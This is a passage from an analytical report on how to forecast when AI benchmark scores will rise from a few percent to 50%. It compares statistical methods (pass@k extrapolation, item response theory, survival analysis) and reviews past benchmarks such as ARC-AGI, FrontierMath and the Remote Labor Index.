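Hu and colleagues set r as low as 1 or 2 to save computation, and stopped at a limit such as 100,000 attempts. They trained two series of small models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. From the models of up to 1.5 billion, they predicted the success rate p of the largest with this formula, where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants fitted to the results:

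p = e^(−c N^(−α))

Their more detailed method fitted a separate curve to each task and averaged the predictions:

| Test | Actual success rate | Predicted | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 4.40% | 3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.352% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emoji) | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

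These predictions are impressive for such low success rates, though the 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues emphasise is the smallest of the four. They were also much easier to make than a forecast of a rival company's model a year ahead, because the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest and all the models in a series shared a design and training data.

Stopping at the first success (r = 1) also biases the estimate upward. A true success probability of 1% gives an average estimate of 4.7%, and a true probability of 10% gives 26%, so a tenfold improvement would look like a 5.5-fold one. Averaging over more tasks would not remove this bias, but using (r − 1)/(K − 1) with r of at least 2 does.

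Even with this finer measurement, performance on five of eight tasks built around unusual patterns improved faster with model size than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts, leaving too few data points to tell whether the formula held.

Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of steps can't explain this acceleration. If each step follows the formula, growth on the whole task slows by their measure, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that one that improves slowly at first eventually overtakes the others. They admit that their evidence for this is superficial. If they are right, early success rates could reflect a mechanism that will contribute little later.

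### Predicting success over more attempts

When 100,000 attempts cost too much, researchers extrapolate from fewer. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaging this over a benchmark requires knowing how p varies between tasks. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and a 0.1% chance on the rest, for an average of about 5%. With 100 attempts per task, it will solve about 55% of them. If it had a 5% chance on every task, it would solve 99%.

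On any one task, the chance of still having no success shrinks exponentially with more attempts. The average success rate over a benchmark, however, often approaches 100% much more slowly, following a power law in the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small group of tasks with tiny success probabilities produces this pattern. How fast the average improves over many attempts therefore depends on the hardest tasks, which a few attempts measure least accurately.

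Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticised the common method of fitting a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes, because the points all come from the same attempts and so are not independent, and because a pattern that holds for small k may not hold for large k. They instead assumed that success probabilities across tasks follow a beta distribution, which they fitted to the number of successes on each task. They also made more attempts on hard tasks. With a total of 10,000 attempts across a whole benchmark, they predicted the results of 10,000 attempts on every task much more accurately than earlier methods did.

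That accuracy depends on the assumed distribution. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) proved that n attempts per task generally can't determine pass@k for k above n, however many tasks there are. Very different distributions of success probability can produce exactly the same pattern of results over n attempts. Adding tasks makes the measurement of that pattern more precise but can't show which distribution produced it.

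Singh and Singh checked how much this matters using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem, in four combinations of model and benchmark. Using 16 attempts per problem, they could estimate the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts only to within a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range was far narrower in some cases, including one in which a single very hard problem accounted for nearly all the remaining failures. They want forecasts based on a beta distribution to be published alongside the range that the data alone allow.

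They also give a bound that doesn't assume a distribution. If a share u of tasks remains unsolved after n attempts, the expected unsolved share after k attempts lies between u^(k/n) and u. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Suvarna and colleagues, 43.8% of tasks remained unsolved after 32 attempts. Even without sampling error, the unsolved share after 320 attempts could be anywhere from 0.03% to 43.8%.

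These methods all treat attempts as independent, so they don't apply to an agent that learns from its earlier failures. They also need cheap and accurate grading. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing an RLI project, one success would take 1,000 attempts on average, or up to $50,000 at $50 each. If judges wrongly passed one failed attempt in 400, there would also be two or three false successes for every real one.

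None of these studies tests whether success over many attempts today predicts a future model's success on the first attempt. The next model is more likely to solve a task that today's model solved once in 100 attempts than one it never solved, but estimating how much more likely requires comparing past generations of models.

### Ability on a common scale

Other benchmarks can supply the history that a new one lacks. Item response theory, developed for designing and marking exams, places test-takers and questions on one scale. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model with ability θ succeeds on a task is:

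P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the task's difficulty, and a, the discrimination, sets how sharply success depends on ability θ. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. The logit of P is a(θ − b), so if ability rises at a constant rate, the odds of success grow by a constant factor each period. This is one justification for fitting a logistic curve.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to whole benchmarks, replacing P with a benchmark's average score. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both using WinoGrande, an easy benchmark.

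On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula did not use dates, so the steady rise was not built in. A straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models arrived.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with updated data, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted later results on this index and three other measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the index and two of the other measures, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate of improvement was uncertain even with a long series of results.

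To forecast a new benchmark this way, a forecaster extends the trend in ability and then converts ability into a score. The conversion needs the benchmark's difficulty and slope (its discrimination), which low scores barely determine. Each row of this table fits a score of 2.5% exactly:

| Slope | Difficulty above the model's ability | Time to 50% at 0.55 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.66 | 6.7 years |
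| 2 | 1.83 | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.7 years |
| 8 | 0.46 | 10 months |

Measurable scores from models of clearly different ability would distinguish these rows, but most models score about zero on a hard new benchmark. With a slope of 1, a model's expected score is 0.09% on a benchmark 7 units above its ability and 0.01% on one 9 units above. Both would normally appear as zero successes in 240 tasks, although the 2-unit gap in difficulty amounts to more than three and a half years of progress. Scores of zero therefore show that a benchmark is hard but put almost no upper limit on its difficulty.

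Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Liu and colleagues, who fitted the formula to individual tasks, left out Cybench security challenges that no model had solved, because the difficulty estimates for those challenges would be unreliable. RLI's rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year corresponds to a slope of about 6 if ability grew by 0.55 units a year, but forecasters could not have estimated that slope from the first score alone.

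A single ability score also leaves out differences between kinds of work. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better on the images. RLI depends heavily on visual work and on operating professional software, so an average of mathematics and coding tests may predict it poorly. According to Liu and colleagues, Epoch's estimates put Gemini 3 Pro ahead of all other models, but it completed only 3 RLI projects while Claude Opus 4.5 completed 9, though both counts are small.

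### From release date to Elo rating to benchmark score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested whether forecasts of benchmark scores improve when a general measure of ability is predicted first. The paper compared six methods, each starting from either a model's release date or the computation used to train it. Two methods predicted the benchmark score directly with an S-curve. The other four predicted a general measure with a straight line, then converted it into a score with an S-curve.

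One of these general measures was PC-1, the single weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. A model's Elo rating rises when its answer is picked, and it rises more when the opponent is highly rated.

The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues divided the models by release date into four groups, fitted each route to the earlier groups and predicted the next. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, for the best models in percentage points:

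| Route | From release date | From training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release date worked better than computation on both indirect routes. A date also reflects improvements in training methods, which let later models do more with the same computation. Zhang and colleagues found that the best score attainable with a given amount of computation kept rising in mathematics but was fairly stable on four of their six benchmarks.

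PC-1 had the smallest error, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their real forecasts because nearly every leading model had a public rating. They ran 17 models with a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, so they made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. They expected the high-elicitation score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

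In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest score from a major developer at the start of 2026. The high-elicitation forecast was about 6 points too high. With the benchmark makers' minimal scaffold, the same model scored about 74%, 20 points above the low-elicitation forecast. Pimpale and colleagues used a different scaffold, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large miss. The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds had shrunk from 29 points to about 7, probably because developers had trained newer models to work as agents. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low.

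An error of 6 points is good for a forecast made nearly a year ahead, and better than the typical error in the backtest. But these forecasts started from scores of 33% and 62%, where the S-curve's position was already clear. Even a typical error of 9.5 points would be far too large for a benchmark at 2.5%, because a forecast of no change would be within that error even if the score quadrupled. The backtest windows were also short, some only two months.

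### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, also measures ability on a common scale. On this scale, tasks that take people longer count as harder for models. Researchers dispute how horizons will grow, and using them to forecast a particular benchmark also depends on human time predicting how hard its tasks are for models.

Liu and colleagues found that tasks that are harder for models often take people longer. They estimated difficulty purely from which models solved which tasks, then compared it with human completion times on METR's 170 tasks. The logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They then estimated human times for Cybench challenges from models' results alone, and 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice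 the actual time. Success rates fell less sharply with difficulty on MLE-bench and GDPval's office work than on METR's tasks and SWE-bench.

Forecasters can turn a horizon into a benchmark forecast by calculating the probability of success on each task from its length and averaging the results. For RLI, this method would have predicted a score of about 23%, far above the actual record of 2.5%. The prediction assumes a horizon of two hours, which is about what leading models had in 2025. It also uses the spread of RLI's project lengths and METR's finding that 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

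In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety checked the assumption by grouping RLI projects by how long the freelancers had taken to complete them. The success rates of the newest models stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The Center concluded that a time horizon fits RLI poorly and kept the success rate as its main measure.

That result rests on few successes, but probably enough to reject METR's pattern. METR's pattern would put about 32 of Fable 5's 38 successes in the shorter half of the projects and 6 in the longer half, while a flat relationship would put about 19 in each.

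The Center's examples help explain the difference. The models could not yet transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which can be quick work for a professional, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's tasks are mostly software, so a longer task tends to contain more of the same kind of work. RLI mixes many kinds of work, and the kind seems to matter more than the length. A forecaster should therefore plot success against human time on the benchmark itself before using a time horizon.

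### Tasks that no model can do yet

All of these methods extrapolate from something models already do. Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works best for tasks models can already do with minimal competence. For tasks they can't do, or do very poorly, he recommended reasoning from what the task requires, such as computation, training data and an easy way to tell good attempts from bad.

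His main evidence is a series of forecasts in which people pictured future AI as a better version of the present kind. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, for example, left out programming, mathematics and image generation. He also warned that extending a straight line through low scores can put success decades away. RLI results support that warning. A line through the records of October 2025 (2.5%) and February 2026 (4.17%) would not reach 50% until 2033, but the record passed 40% about nine months later.

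That is an argument against straight lines more than against extrapolation in general, since the logistic curve fitted to RLI's records up to July came much closer to the November score. Erdil's alternative is also too coarse to predict when models will reach a given benchmark score. He compared the computation available for finding better algorithms with an upper bound on the computation that evolution used to produce the human brain. From this he estimated at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which can't be converted into a score on RLI's 240 freelance projects.

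A forecaster can combine the two kinds of reasoning by dividing a benchmark's tasks into two groups. If any model has completed a task at least once, even over repeated attempts, or has come close, the forecaster can extrapolate. For the remaining tasks, the forecaster has to ask what is missing. A model that can't open the required program may succeed as soon as someone installs it, as RLI's change of software in July 2026 made possible for some projects. But if a model fails because it can't follow a fast-moving game, it needs a new ability, and the forecaster can't predict from existing scores when that will come.

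## How fast earlier benchmarks rose from a few percent

Forecasters can also look at how long a reference class, or set of comparable past benchmarks, took to climb from a few percent. The table includes benchmarks whose record score was once near or below 10%, whether or not it later reached 50%. Where it is uncertain when a score crossed a threshold, the table gives a date by which it had done so.

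| Benchmark | Tasks | First score | Passed 10% | Passed 50% | Passed 90% | Logits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, language models only | 100 | 0%, 2020 | 2024 | December 2024 | By July 2026 | At least 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.4%, October 2023 | 2024 | By December 2024 | After January 2026 | 3.4 |
| OSWorld | 369 | 12.2%, April 2024 | At launch | By September 2025 | Unclear | 1.7 |
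| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 8%, January 2025 | 2025 | By April 2026 | Not by November 2026 | 2.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | 3%, March 2025 | 2025 | December 2025 | By July 2026 | 5.1 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 48, later 41 | 13%, October 2025 | By October 2025 | By June 2026 | September 2026 | 5.9 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 2.5%, October 2025 | July 2026 | Not by November 2026 | Not by November 2026 | 3.2 |
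| ARC-AGI-3 | 55 | 0.5%, March 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 | September 2026, with another scaffold | 13 |

The last column gives the average growth in logits from the first score to a score above 50% or, for RLI, to the latest score. A rise from 3% to 50% is about 3.5 logits.

### Changes of version and tools

*AI Benchmarks*, which summarises Stanford's yearly AI Index reports, says scores on SWE-bench rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in 2024. Both figures are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human reviewers had checked. The benchmark's original paper, from October 2023, reported 1.96% on a larger set of 2,294 problems. A forecaster who measured growth from 1.96% to 71.7% would add 0.8 logits just by changing the task set. *AI Benchmarks* also describes a rise from 60% to nearly 100% over the following year, which is hard to reconcile with the best score from a major developer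 still being 80.9% at the start of 2026.

OSWorld tests whether models can operate a desktop computer. Scores started slightly above 10%, and in September 2025 Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a corrected version. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, but that version awards partial credit, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in the paper that introduced it in January 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution, according to a results page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The software company Vellum lists 60.9% and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Tools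 therefore added 0.2 to 0.3 logits to these models' scores, a small part of the 3.5-logit rise from the original 8% to the 74.2% that Fable 5.2 scored with tools in November 2026.

Progress on this exam has slowed since the record passed 50%. Between April and November 2026, the best score with tools rose by 0.45 logits, about a third as fast as before. So the time scores take to reach 50% on a benchmark can be a poor guide to when they will reach 90%.

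FrontierMath Tier 4 contains 48 mathematics problems that can take researchers days to solve. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions. That access does not seem to explain the result, because five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs were among the other 20, which Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI.

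Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It corrected 12 of Tier 4's original 50 problems and removed seven, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. On the new version, OpenAI's launch tables list 87.8% for Claude Fable 5, a model from June, and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September. These percentages match 36 and 40 successes on 41 problems.

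If no model could have earned credit for the 19 faulty problems, GPT-5 Pro's six successes would have been about a fifth of the sound problems, and the growth rate would fall from 5.9 to about 5.1 logits a year. Even after this fairly harsh correction, the rise is among the fastest in the table. Epoch AI had also made smaller repairs earlier. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one case in which Epoch AI corrected a problem and reran every model that had scored over 10%. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem.

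### ARC-AGI and the arrival of reasoning models

The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

ARC-AGI-1 is the clearest case of scores staying low for years and then rising suddenly. Language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the jump to reasoning models. Non-reasoning language models still did poorly in March 2026.

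ARC-AGI-1 belongs in the table only if programs written specially for the puzzles are excluded, because one of them had already scored about 20% in a 2020 contest. With those programs included, the record rose slowly, reaching only around 34% by early 2024, even though developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The date of the crossing also depends on whether an unreleased version of o3 counts. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 was different, and it scored 41% to 53% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*.

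ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, leaving out the kinds of task that brute-force search could solve and designing new ones to target the weaknesses of reasoning models. The best measured score was 3%, although ARC Prize estimated 4% for an early version of o3. Three months later, ARC Prize's *Which AI Reasoning Model is Best?* still described "common and complete failure" on the benchmark. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 50% in December 2025, scoring 54.2%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

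Part of this rise may come from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation suspects that developers' training data includes many examples of the puzzle format, intentionally or not. Scores on a benchmark that attracts less attention might rise more slowly.

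### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The model receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how many actions the model takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time. If people need h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the level's score is:

min(1.15, h/a)²

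A model scores 1% on a level if it takes 100 actions where people take 10. Each level's weight is proportional to its position in the game, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

This formula gives very low scores for partial success. A model that finishes only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as people, scores 6.7%. A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. So a score of 25% doesn't necessarily mean that the model fails most of the games, and logits are only a rough measure of growth here.

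ARC Prize (2026) gave a top score of 0.26% when it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, and its paper later listed 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported lower scores, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The record rose to 1.5% on 1 June, then to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% with Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. A logistic curve through the March and June records would have reached 50% in February 2027. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% on 3 September 2026, scoring 62.7% on the standard scaffold.

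Squaring the efficiency makes the curve steeper, but it doesn't explain the whole rise. The testers stop a model once it has used about five times as many actions as people, so any level it completes earns at least about 4%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, so it completed at most about an eighth of the levels by weight. Astra must have completed at least 62.7%, or five times as much.

The test conditions also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in June the testers reworded the standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from turn to turn. They did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. In July OpenAI argued that two general settings would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's designer, François Chollet, accepted such settings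 if they were not made for the benchmark and every customer could use them.

Astra's 99.9% comes from a scaffold of this kind, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. On the standard scaffold, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. ARC Prize reports the results from both scaffolds in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and plans to keep listing them separately.

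### Slow and unfinished cases

Models have passed 50% on every benchmark in the table except RLI, partly because benchmarks on which models do well are easier to find. Developers include them in launch announcements, which makes later scores easy to collect. A benchmark on which nobody makes progress tends to get little attention. ZeroBench, for example, is a set of 100 visual puzzles, and every model its makers tested in February 2025 scored zero. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra include neither ZeroBench nor any test of resistance to adversarial inputs, so the tables don't show whether models have improved on either.

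Scores on a benchmark can rise quickly for the best models but slowly for systems with limited computation. The ARC Prize contests limit the computation each entry can use, and in 2025 the limit was about $50 worth. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 under that limit was 24%, and no entry in 2024 or 2025 reached the 85% needed for the grand prize. A forecast about cheap systems would have needed a different reference class from one about the best models at any price.

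New benchmarks can also miss the early part of the rise in scores. *Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces scores on FrontierCode Diamond, a test of writing maintainable code. In a single table, GPT-5.5 has 5.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 has 13.4% and Fable 5 has 29.3%. On OpenAI's new version of ExploitBench, built from security flaws found between June and August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol has 5.5% and Astra has 39.0%. Ordered by model release date, these scores rise steeply from a few percent, but each table presents the low and high scores together, so neither shows a time when the record was that low.

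The blog Live in the Future lists six benchmarks that have saturated, including ImageNet and SWE-bench Verified, and finds that they typically lasted about two years. It uses this figure to predict how long a benchmark launched in 2026 will last. But the list excludes benchmarks that have not saturated, however old they are, so the prediction is biased toward short lifespans.

The same selection makes scores on recent benchmarks seem to rise faster than scores on older ones. A benchmark launched in March 2026 could count as finished by December 2026 only if it took less than nine months. If half of the spring's new benchmarks reach 50% within nine months and the other half take five years, a list of finished cases will contain only the fast half.

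### Including the unfinished cases

Statisticians call an unfinished case right-censored, meaning that they know only that its waiting time is longer than some value. *Too much information* (2022) describes this problem for programs that solve logic formulas. If a researcher stops a program early, they know only that its full running time is longer than the time already spent. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

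The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses both kinds of case. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) gives it in this form, where S(t) is the estimated share of cases that last longer than t:

S(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all event times tⱼ up to t

For benchmarks, the event is passing 50%. dⱼ is the number of benchmarks that pass 50% at time tⱼ, and nⱼ is the number that forecasters were still following just before then. RLI had been below 50% for 12 months at its latest score, so it counts toward nⱼ up to month 12 and then leaves the calculation without counting as a success or a failure.

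| Months since first score | Still followed | Passed 50% | Estimated share still below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 88% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 75% |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 63% |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 31% |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 16% |
| 54 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The median time to pass 50% is 14 months. A quarter of the cases took eight months or less, and three quarters took 18 months or less. The MATH benchmark of competition problems took about 16 months, which is within this range.

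Missing slow cases could change these numbers a lot. If four more benchmarks had started at a few percent in early 2025 and were still below 50% after 20 months, including them would raise the median time to reach 50% from 14 months to 18, and the estimated share still below 50% after 18 months from 16% to 47%. A forecaster who left them out because they hadn't yet reached 50% would still get 14 months and 16%.

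The method assumes that scores rise at least as fast on benchmarks that drop out as on those that stay. This assumption fails if evaluators stop testing a benchmark because its scores aren't moving. Forecasters can best guard against this by listing every benchmark that opened below 10% in a given period before looking up its later scores. A benchmark with no later scores should be counted as unfinished at its last known score.

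### What two studies of saturation found

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined a larger and more systematic sample of 60 text-based benchmarks. They started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in developers' reports between January 2022 and November 2025, kept those with at least five appearances and usable leaderboards, then added some that were widely cited and others that filled gaps. They acknowledge that the sample leans towards popular benchmarks.

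They call a benchmark saturated when its top models can't be reliably told apart and their scores are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable at a lower level, they call it stagnated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its standard error:

index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

An index close to 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation.

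However, the index does not distinguish benchmarks that models have nearly solved from those on which they have stalled. At launch, RLI's best model had completed 6 projects and its fifth-best had completed 3 or 4, which gives an index above 0.9. RLI therefore counted as very highly saturated even though its best model failed 97.5% of the projects. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated doesn't show that models had nearly solved that many.

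Akhtar and colleagues sort benchmarks into five saturation categories, and a benchmark's category also depends on how they estimate noise. To stop huge test sets from dominating, they used the square root of the number of tasks, so 240 tasks count as about 15. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their ranking changed little.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more tasks mean a smaller standard error in the formula. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four benchmarks did so. Citations and appearances in developers' reports did not predict saturation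 after adjusting for age.

The most useful result for a forecaster may be that 45% of the benchmarks over five years old were not saturated, which shows that many tests stay informative for a long time. This is not evidence that their scores stayed low, because an unsaturated benchmark may have a high record score and still separate the leading models.

In the second study, *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) followed robotics benchmarks over time, combining 395,092 simulated trials by 44 robot-control systems. They put the systems and tasks on one Elo scale, where a 120-point increase in a system's rating doubles its odds of success. They called a benchmark saturated when the best system was expected to score at least 50% on nine tenths of its tasks.

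Benchmarks that were hard at release saturated 7 to 21 months later. The two parts of SimplerEnv took 7 and 21 months, the randomised half of RoboTwin 2.0 took 16, and LIBERO took at most 12. RoboDojo, released in July 2026, had not yet saturated. Yang and colleagues expect it to saturate around September 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2027 to January 2028.

These times are close to those in the first table, but "hard" is defined less strictly here. The best average score on randomised RoboTwin stayed at 46% for more than a year after its release, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. RoboDojo's record rose from 21% to 42% within four months. Both were well above a few percent early on, and RoboDojo and some of the other benchmarks give partial credit. The half of RoboTwin without randomised scenes was already saturated at release, so the range of 7 to 21 months excludes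 it.

On the Elo scale, the best system gained only about 70 points a year, or 0.4 logits, until June 2026. At that pace, going from 3% to 50% on a fixed set of tasks would take more than eight years. Since then the pace has been about 730 points a year, or 4.2 logits, which would cut the time to ten months. Early robotics benchmarks saturated within two years despite the slow pace before June 2026, probably in part because teams trained their systems separately for each benchmark. For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97% of LIBERO trials, but its Elo level was 657 points lower on RoboDojo.

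General-purpose models may exceed the forecast for RoboDojo. Anthropic reported an average score of 65% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, when the best system used in the fit had scored 42%. Yang and colleagues left that result out of their calculations because Anthropic had not published scores for each task.

### What this implies for a benchmark at 3%

The benchmarks in the first table started anywhere from 0% to 13%, so their waiting times aren't fully comparable. Dividing 3.5 logits by each benchmark's growth rate puts them on the same footing:

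| Benchmark | Kind of task | Months from 3% to 50% at its average pace |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | 3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grid puzzles | 8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software bugs | 12 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 13 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert exam questions | 18 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 25 |

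An average pace isn't meaningful for ARC-AGI-1, because nearly all of its growth came in the last few months. If we count it as a wait of four and a half years, the median of the eight cases is just over a year, and the middle half runs from about 8 to 21 months. The Kaplan–Meier estimate gave a median of 14 months. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that a new benchmark at 3% will take 12 to 18 months to reach 50%. The upper end allows for slow benchmarks that were overlooked.

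The eight cases are also not fully independent. Three come from the same foundation, and five passed or nearly reached 50% between December 2025 and November 2026 because of a few successive generations of models from the same developers. If progress slowed across the industry, forecasts for many new benchmarks would all be too early.

Scores tended to rise fastest on tasks with answers that a computer can check. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current reasoning models can automate a kind of work if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether they succeeded. That is consistent with the results on the mathematics and puzzle benchmarks. For a new benchmark of this kind, a median nearer eight months seems reasonable. Humanity's Last Exam fits the pattern less well, because most of its answers are easy to check but its scores rose less than half as fast as FrontierMath's.

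Benchmarks that involve operating software or satisfying a human judge took one to two years on this measure, and a median of about 18 months would suit them better. There are only two of them, and they started earlier than some of the fast ones, so their slower pace may be due as much to when they started as to the type of task. For robots, the forecast depends almost entirely on whether the pace since June 2026 continues.

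These figures apply to a new benchmark with a starting score of 3%. If a benchmark has already stayed at 3% for 18 months, the median no longer applies, because only ARC-AGI-1 is known to have stayed below 50% for longer than that. It passed 50% when a new kind of model arrived, and its earlier scores gave almost no indication of when that would happen.

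## How well earlier forecasts from low scores turned out

Since 2021, several groups have assigned probabilities to future benchmark scores and later published how accurate their forecasts were. A forecast's median, the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to beat or miss, can be too low or too high. The interval can also be too narrow, so that the forecaster treats a result as nearly impossible without good reason. Forecasters can correct medians that are too low by assuming a faster trend, and narrow intervals by allowing for more uncertainty, usually in both directions.

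### The MATH benchmark at 6.9%

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people forecast what the record score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Only MATH, a set of competition math problems, had a record near zero when the contest opened, at 6.9%.

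| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

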